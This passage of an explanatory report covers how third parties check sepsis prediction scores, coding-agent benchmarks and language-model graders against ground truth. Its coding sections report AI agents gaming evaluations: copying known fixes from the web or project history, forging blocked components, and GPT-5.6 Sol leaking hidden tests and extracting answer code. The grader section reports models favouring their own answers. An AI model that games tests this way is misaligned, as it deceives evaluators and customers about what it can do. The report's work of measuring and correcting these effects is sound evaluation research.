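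The definition of sepsis also determines the recorded onset time. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions drawn from eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A validation study would count an alert three hours before onset as an early warning, but the alert would come four hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started antibiotics. The size of that gap is uncertain because the study used only eight cases.

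### When the score follows the doctor

Suppose a doctor suspects a feverish patient has sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders enter the record, the score rises, and an hour later the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. A validation study would count this as a correct prediction, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. Researchers call this label leakage, and the original Epic score was exposed to it because antibiotics were among its inputs.

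Kamran and colleagues measured the effect on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They calculated the results three times, each time discarding more late predictions. The last row includes only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
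|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alert was right about as often as a guess about any patient in the hospital. This situation is common. In 84.8% of the sepsis stays, clinicians had ordered something before the patient met the criteria.

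Leakage probably explains only part of the fall. A record contains less information early in a stay, so any score would do worse then. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The method may also be a little harsh, because it uses each patient's highest score. Someone who never needs any of those orders has a whole stay to reach a high score, while a sepsis patient may have only an hour or two. Even so, the AUC of Epic's score fell further than the simple model's, and 0.47 is still too low to be useful to a doctor.

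Treatment can also distort the result. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient's organs never fail, the patient does not meet the definition, and a successful alert counts as a false alarm. Conversely, Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help create the case it is credited with predicting. The definition also leaves out sepsis patients who were never treated.

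Running the score silently removes the part of this problem caused by the alerts. At Mass General Brigham, the software stored its predictions without showing them to clinicians. Doctors still treated patients on their own judgement, so a patient they successfully treated early would not appear as a case.

### Epic's reply and its second version

After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. This is a fair point in principle, because a score that only matches the doctor's judgement could still speed up treatment, and accuracy figures wouldn't show that.

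There is little evidence of a benefit, though. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study of Epic's model that shows a possible improvement in outcomes. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert, and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. But the hospital may also have started to notice milder cases, which would lower the odds of death without saving anyone. For example, if 20 of 100 sepsis patients die one year, and the next year the hospital finds 50 more patients with mild sepsis and 20 people die again, the odds of death fall by 38%. Another study, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that patients did not get antibiotics any sooner with the score.

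Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Epic's own tests at three sites gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. The largest outside test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), followed 227,091 visits at four health systems that had all retrained the model locally.

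| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were right at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the results supported the vendor's figures. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. They also found little or no loss in performance when they counted only scores from before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. With the cutoff at the first lactate order, however, the AUC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that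 performance did not fall significantly.

The last row of the table excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a complete blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour unless the patient has one. At Michigan, the 60% of remaining cases that the score detected make up only about 42% of all the sepsis cases in the row above. The alerts were also live during the study, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the accuracy. They are somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed the same and that the sites had already been using alerts from the old version.

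As of August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Adjusting the score to one hospital

The simplest adjustment is to move the threshold. Epic recommends starting at 25 for the second version, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston. At those hospitals, a threshold of 25 gave a sensitivity of 62%. Michigan would have caught less than 60% of its cases at that threshold, and Emory more. A hospital might also want several thresholds. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all visits but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

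Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. Recalibration changes what a score means, which is useful because a 60 from Epic's model does not mean a 60% risk. If 300 patients at a hospital have a peak score of around 40 and 60 of them develop sepsis, the hospital can read a 40 as a risk of about 20%. Neither adjustment makes the score better at telling patients apart, because only retraining, which Epic calls localisation, changes the ranking of patients. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends retraining on at least 35,000 visits, which may be a lot for a small hospital.

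A hospital can't safely rely on another hospital's results instead. Patel and colleagues report AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the original version at nine hospitals in a single network. One reason results vary is that patients differ. Sepsis that begins in hospital, often in somebody with several other illnesses, seems harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Laboratories also differ, and a hospital that is slow to run blood counts gets fewer usable scores.

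Results can differ between studies even at one hospital. At Michigan, 12% of the original version's alerts at a threshold of 6 were correct in the 2021 study, and 8% were correct in the comparable row of the 2024 study. The AUCs were almost identical, but sepsis was less common in the second group, and the two teams had defined it slightly differently.

The rules for showing alerts need testing as well. Most of the AUCs above use the highest score from each stay, but doctors have to respond to alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues measured the version without local training both ways. Its AUC was 0.86 per stay, but 0.62 when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with a locally trained model and the same eight-hour window, but the two teams averaged their predictions differently,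 so local training may not account for all of the gap.

Many hospitals mute the score for some hours after each alert to limit the false alerts, and Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced the alert that would have come just before the patient became septic. A hospital that validates the score with muting off and then turns muting on for its staff has therefore tested a different tool from the one its staff will use.

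## Coding benchmarks checked against expert review

Third parties have checked coding benchmarks against the judgement of experienced programmers who read the code. They use this judgement as a proxy because, unlike a hospital, which eventually finds out which of its patients had sepsis, a company choosing an AI coding agent rarely has a record of how agents' code turned out months later.

### How a past software change becomes a test

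SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from open-source projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code. People report bugs there in "issues" and propose fixes in pull requests, which a project's maintainers review before merging. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent gets the text of a resolved issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own patch. The patch must pass two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass on a correct fix. The other passes both before and after the fix, and is used to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

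Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were impossible to solve from the issue text. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers to each, and in 2024 released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that seemed sound.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, followed with a harder benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and some of the tasks would take a professional days. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects. Scale AI's staff turned each change into a problem statement and a list of requirements to give an agent enough information to pass the tests. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* adds that the public code's licences should make AI developers less likely to train on it. GPT-5 had the highest initial score, 23.3%.

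Grading code by running tests is cheap and looks objective. But the original programmers wrote most of the tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether maintainers would accept the patches that pass these tests. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers either accepted a patch or asked for changes. When they asked for changes, they gave as the main reason that the patch didn't solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that its code was of poor quality.

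Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also measured how often these maintainers rejected good work. It had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged, without telling them which patches people had written. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches.

METR treats this 68% as a perfect score. If maintainers would merge an agent's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. A patch that fails the tests counts as rejected. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests. On average, the agents' test scores were 24.2 percentage points above their adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

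The adjustment is reasonable but rough. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so dividing 34% by it could give anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. The next section covers a correction that allows for both wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches.

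The maintainers probably rejected many of the human patches over small things, since they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. But this strictness doesn't seem to explain the gap, because METR found a very similar one when it counted a patch as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way there. The gap also appeared in all three projects.

The study's evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn it was reversed.

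METR interprets the gap cautiously. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a person whose pull request gets a complaint about style usually fixes it and resubmits. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only a few minutes' more work, and better instructions might have prevented some of the problems. The review was also artificial because the issues were old, the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

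### OpenAI's two audits

METR assumed that the tests rarely fail a good patch. It checked this with the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI reached a much more negative conclusion in February 2026. At least six engineers examined each of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original fix. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description did not mention, and the other flawed tasks had different problems. For example, one task requires a program to read type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

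The two findings conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which is where faulty tests should be most common. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the audit left 362 tasks unchecked. Even when a test could reject correct code, many of the patches that fail it are wrong anyway. METR's 27 tasks are also too few to settle the question.

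OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later, in July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had checked the instructions, tests and past attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, then a researcher made the final judgement. That review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

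It sorted the faults into four kinds, three of which normally push scores down:

- **Overly strict tests** reject working code. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes an agent that solved a Pro task correctly but failed because the tests tried to import something that existed only in the original programmer's version.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out something the tests check and the agent couldn't reasonably infer.
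- **Misleading prompts** contradict the tests. In a case from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two.
- **Low-coverage tests** push scores up, because they check too little of the requested feature and an incomplete fix can pass.

The engineers' review and the agent-assisted review differed most on low coverage. The engineers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The two reviews therefore differ on both how many tasks are broken and how far the faults inflate scores.

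The 445 tasks the filter did not flag had no deep review, so the 30% figure could be too low. The filter also used failed attempts, so it may have been better at detecting tests that reject good code than tests that accept bad code.

OpenAI also had a stake in the result because the benchmark ranks OpenAI's models (a later section covers such conflicts of interest). The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, scored 31 points on Pro with GPT-5.5, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But OpenAI also had to admit that its advice in February had been wrong. Its finding is more credible now because the company behind the benchmark has also found many faults.

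### Scale AI's repair

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI and Reflection AI, describes a revised version of the 731 public tasks. The two main audits also flagged 200 tasks, but not the same 200 as OpenAI's. For one of the audits, four combinations of agent and model attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. Then 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. They could correct an instruction, but they didn't rewrite tests to match it, since weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, had to solve each corrected task from its new text before it went into the release.

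The new version discards 89 of the 731 tasks and repairs 391, so 480 tasks, or 66%, were affected. This doesn't mean that 66% of the old scores were wrong. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the problem was in the grading setup or environment, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests and sometimes ran out of memory. The remaining 252 tasks are close in number to the 249 that OpenAI's engineers called broken, although the two teams used different criteria and a few of the 252 had no real defect.

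Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, and the weakest system in the paper solved 87.2%. Some of this high performance is clearly due to the repairs. In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instruction led agents to report "Sample.app". No agent had passed the task before the repair, which added an instruction to remove the suffix. All five systems in a follow-up comparison passed the repaired task.

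A higher score after a repair doesn't prove that the test is now right, though, because an easier test would also raise scores. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked for this from outside. A language model tried to write patches that passed a task's tests without properly fixing the issue, and it succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks. The success rate depends on which model writes the patches. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older model found such patches for 22.4% and a newer one for 57.8%.

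An agent trying to fix the bug would seldom write such a patch, so the 23% is not an estimate of how many V2 passes are wrong. On DeepSWE, a rival benchmark, Rajan could exploit 9 of 112 tasks, but language models that reviewed 1,344 passing leaderboard patches judged only 12 to be wrong. The weak tests matter more if a developer trains a model on tasks like these and rewards it for passing.

### Answers an agent remembers or looks up

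Even a perfect test can't show how the agent got its answer. The fixes in these benchmarks have been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training, which researchers call contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each Verified task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the new code and the exact line numbers of the change.

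*The SWE-Bench Illusion* describes a broader test, in which models had to name the file containing a bug from the issue text alone. They were correct up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but no more than 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. This suggests that the models remembered the SWE-bench projects, although the other projects may have had less obvious file names.

Contamination also means that a test fault that usually lowers scores can favor the most contaminated model. Every agent should fail a test that requires a name the task doesn't state, but an agent that has memorized the original fix can pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned that a required parameter had appeared in the software "around 4.1 or 4.2", a version detail that wasn't in the task. OpenAI found less contamination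 in Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

An agent with internet access doesn't need to remember anything. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own coding agent, published a study of answer retrieval by Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. A language model read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at all 731 Pro tasks, without knowing which had passed, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. It had done so in 63% of the successful attempts. Usually it found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web. In 9% of all attempts it searched the project's saved history, which still contained the future fix. (SWE-bench has since removed future history from its own tasks.)

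Cursor then deleted the history, blocked almost all internet access and reran the test. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a percentage point.

It would be wrong to subtract every success that involved retrieval. Those successes made up about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, so removing them all would leave 32%, but the agent scored 73% when it couldn't look anything up. It could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without retrieval. Dan and colleagues saw something similar while preparing V2. One model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks, and it still solved 237 of them when GitHub was blocked.

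Chance could explain part of any such drop, since agents don't solve the same tasks every time, but it probably isn't the main explanation. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair called SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while only 15 failures became passes. How often agents retrieve answers varies a lot. Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its V2 attempts with the network open, and Jain notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping made it try to retrieve answers more often.

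Cursor found the retrieval through log analysis, the systematic examination of what an agent received, did and submitted. Kirgis and colleagues argue that pass rates aren't credible without it. Log analysis can also reveal that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues list broken tools, refusals that count as failures, and a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate one model by 16%. But retrieval is easier to detect in logs than memory, because an agent that remembers a fix can type it in without looking it up.

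When network blocking kept agents in the V2 tests from downloading a software component, some forged one. The forged files weren't part of the submitted patch, but they were in the agent's workspace, so the solutions passed when the tests ran there. Dan and colleagues now grade each patch on a clean copy of the project, where those solutions fail.

### Three time horizons from one evaluation

Evaluators who find that a model cheated must still decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this decision in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent setup. On one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another,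 it extracted the source code containing the expected answer.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. The table shows its success rate under each way of treating the cheating, next to METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Cheating counts as | Hypothetical success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 of 10 (20%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
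| Nothing (attempt left out) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The same attempts could therefore put the model either behind its competitors or far ahead of them.

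METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which suits a customer who wants to know how often the agent will deliver honest work. It is less suitable for judging what a model could do at its most dangerous, because a model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it, as Cursor's figures suggest. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, since stealing an answer key takes different skills from writing the software. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

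METR regards none of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was probably the best it could do, but its conclusion depended partly on the developer's own measurements.

### Why one correction factor won't do

A customer can't calculate a standard discount for published scores from the number of broken tasks alone. The best score on the original Pro, as of OpenAI's audit, was 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. Without the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken, 482 remain. The agent solved 100% of those if all 144 of its failures were on broken tasks, and about 70% if none were. Only the results for individual tasks can narrow this range, and they still wouldn't show which passes came from memory.

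Applying the same discount to every model's score also leaves the rankings unchanged, although the errors differ between models and correcting them can change the order. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that Jain also tested, Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% under the usual conditions but lost by 71.6% to 76.1% with the leaks closed.

The discount would also depend on what the customer wants to know. METR's gap is based on whether a maintainer would merge a patch without further work. A company whose engineers review all patches and send them back for fixes should expect a smaller gap. A company that merges whatever passes the tests may want to count only the patches that don't work and ignore untidy code.

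Some customers have built their own tests instead. Snowflake, a data company, has a repository of 63,000 source files, mostly in Java and C++. *Snowflake's Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks made from the company's merged pull requests. Agents passed 80% of attempts at changes in Java alone but 55% at changes that spanned Java and C++, a difference that a score on Python projects would not have shown. The code is private, so agents are less likely to have seen the answers. Snowflake is also a vendor, because it uses the test to develop its own coding agent. It still grades patches with the tests that shipped with each pull request, so its engineers would need to read some of the passing patches to find out how many they would merge.

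## Language models used as graders

Developers and their customers often use a language model to grade work that a program can't test, such as an apology to a passenger or an answer to a medical question. The grader receives a prompt with the task, the answer and usually a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and returns a verdict, a score or a ranking of several answers. The company that built the grader may also have built one of the models being graded. OpenAI's models are the most popular graders in medical benchmarks, according to a review cited in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026).

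To test a grader, a third party has people label a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compares the labels with the verdicts. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the comparison gives the sensitivity and specificity from the first section, where a "case" is a failed answer. For scores, the third party must check whether the grader ranks answers correctly and whether its scores are too high or too low.

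### Harsh graders and sensitive prompts

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below. All 12 had a correlation with the human marks of between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school that chose a grader by correlation would have missed the biggest difference between the models, which was how harshly they marked.

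With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with the human markers but failed with one cheap model. Correcting for the model's average harshness, using 100 essays with human marks, reduced this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that the human markers had failed. The human marks came from essay-correction websites and may not be very reliable. Two trained people marked each essay in a second set, in English, and their average marks differed by about 1% of the scale. The models' average marks were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale.

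Having the same model mark an essay several times made its marks steadier but not much more accurate. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English rubric, the order of the models from harshest to most lenient changed a lot (a rank correlation of 0.56), though paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric hardly changed it (0.89). A third party should therefore test the exact prompt it plans to use.

The order of the answers can matter even more. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed four open-weight models the same pairs of answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts reversed. A grader choosing at random would reverse only half of the time, so these models must have systematically favored a position. Averaging the two orders removes that preference, but it turns every reversed pair into a tie. Grading a long list in one go causes a similar problem, because each score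 can depend on earlier ones. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) recommends shuffling the items and using a statistical model that allows for the dependence.

### Favouritism towards related models

Ansari and colleagues found that eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, all favoured their own answers when grading. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. A model could rank its own answer first because that answer was the best, so the study compared how different models ranked the same answer. On average, a model put its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models put it. All eight favoured themselves with or without a rubric, and telling the models who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect.

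This measures favouritism relative to other models rather than to doctors. It may be an underestimate, because one of the seven outside graders always came from the same company and could share the preference.

Awuni and colleagues tested for that family preference with older models, none of which graded its own answers. In a simple comparison, the Qwen grader appeared to favour its family by 16 percentage points and the Yi grader appeared to have no bias. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's were the weakest. When the researchers compared how much support the same family's answers got from different graders, Qwen and Yi each had a bias of 7.6 points. Across four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

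Models may score their own answers higher partly because they give higher scores to text that is predictable to them. The bias shrank by 61% in a statistical model that accounted for predictability. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, some older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. A customer comparing two models would do best to use a grader from a third company, and still test it on answers from both models.

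### When the vendor updates the grader

When the pass rate of an airline's AI agent falls from one month to the next, the agent may have gotten worse or the grader may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell which happened, and simulates an unannounced grader change by giving the same grader a harsher prompt. The simplest check is to regrade a saved set of old conversations. The conversations are the same, so if their scores change by more than they do between two runs of the same grader version, the grader has changed.

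Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the marks shifted in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Regrading 20 stored essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

An average can miss a worse problem, such as a grader that gives nearly everything the same score. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open-weight models score machine-learning research proposals. After the update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the grader gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, so someone reading a few of them would probably not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some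 of the spread in scores, and the same version's scores for code reviews did not bunch together in this way. Between the two versions, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, but only about 14 percentage points of this were due to the update, because the older version was already inconsistent.

Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 grader calls on stored items of known quality before switching to a new version of the grader. If the new version is harsher or more lenient but ranks the items in the same order, the customer can convert between the old and new scales. If it changes the order, the customer has to regrade the old items or keep the old version. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the customer shouldn't use it. In a trial on the update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 48 stored items correctly showed that the new version was stricter, but the change measured on them was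 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 on a larger set.

### Correcting a failure rate for the grader's errors

METR's adjustment for strict maintainers accounted for good patches the maintainers rejected but not for bad ones they accepted. The Rogan-Gladen correction accounts for both kinds of error. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders.

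Suppose an airline wants to know what share of its agent's conversations fail. The conversations the grader flags are a mix of real failures and good conversations flagged by mistake.

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

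and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed failure rate of 12% is corrected to (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 9.3%. For example, if 933 of 10,000 conversations fail, the grader correctly flags about 747 of them and wrongly flags about 453 of the 9,067 good ones. That makes 1,200 flags, or 12% of the total.

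This grader's raw rate is too high when the true failure rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%. The raw rate also understates improvements. If an agent's true failure rate fell from 30% to 10%, the raw rate would fall only from 27.5% to 12.5%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction assumes a grader better than random guessing, meaning one that flags failures more often than good answers. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. A grader that barely meets this condition isn't much use either. For the small grader that Im tested on airline conversations, the denominator was only about 0.045, and a measured specificity one percentage point higher would have raised the corrected failure rate from 43% to about 54%.

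### Uncertain error rates and rare failures

The calculation above treats 0.80 and 0.95 as exact, but they are estimates from a limited number of human labels. Suppose people labelled 100 failed conversations and 100 good ones, and the grader wrongly flagged five of the good ones. In a different sample of 100 good conversations, it might have wrongly flagged three, which would make the corrected rate 11.7%, or eight, which would make it 5.6%.

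Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula. Here *p* is the observed rate, *t* the corrected rate, *n* the number of conversations with only a grader's verdict, and *g* and *f* the numbers of good and failed conversations with human labels:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*g* + *t*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*f*] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

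For 10,000 graded conversations and those 200 labels, the 95% interval around 9.3% runs from about 4% to 15%, without the adjustment that Lee and colleagues make for small samples. If the airline knew the two error rates exactly, the interval would run from 8.5% to 10.2%. Grading another million conversations would therefore barely narrow it, but adding labels or choosing them better would help. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, 157 would go to good conversations and 43 to failed ones, which would reduce the margin from 5.3 points to about 4.5.

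Correcting the observed rate is much harder when failures are rare. With the same grader, an observed rate of 4% becomes (0.04 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or −1.3%. A grader with 95% specificity should flag about 5% of conversations even if none of them failed, so 4% is less than false positives alone should produce. Either the specificity is higher than 95% or chance lowered the number of flags. Lee and colleagues replace negative interval limits with zero, which is sensible as long as nobody reads the result as proof that the agent never fails. With the same 200 labels, the interval would run from zero to about 4.5%.

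Now suppose that one conversation in 1,000 fails. Among 10,000 conversations the grader would catch eight of the ten failures and raise about 500 false alarms. If its specificity were 94.9% instead of 95%, it would raise about ten more, as many as all the real failures. Measuring the specificity to within a tenth of a point would take about 180,000 labels of good conversations. The airline would do better to have people read the 500 or so flagged conversations, which would find the eight failures but not the two that the grader missed. (Graders inside auditing agents face the same difficulty when they look for rare misbehaviour.)

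### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the grader's sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any study that combines a small set of real observations with a machine-learning system's predictions. For a grader, it has three steps:

1. Run the grader on a large sample and take the average.
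2. Have people label a small random sample that the grader has also marked, and calculate the human rate minus the grader's rate.
3. Add that difference to the average from the first step.

Suppose the grader flags 12% of 10,000 conversations. In a separate random sample of 400, it flags 52 (13%), while human reviewers find 40 failures (10%). The grader's rate in the sample is 3 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all conversations is 12% − 3%, or 9%. The human labels alone would give 10%, but the grader flagged a slightly larger share of the 400 than of the 10,000, which suggests that the smaller sample happened to contain more failures than usual.

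A refined version gives the grader a weight between 0 and 1:

estimate = human rate + weight × (grader's rate on the large sample − grader's rate on the small sample)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the grader is biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the weight that minimizes the estimate's variance. In this example, that weight is about 0.57. The table compares the methods on the same data, assuming the grader caught 32 of the 40 failures.

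| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 12.0% | ±0.6 points |
| Human labels alone | 10.0% | ±2.9 points |
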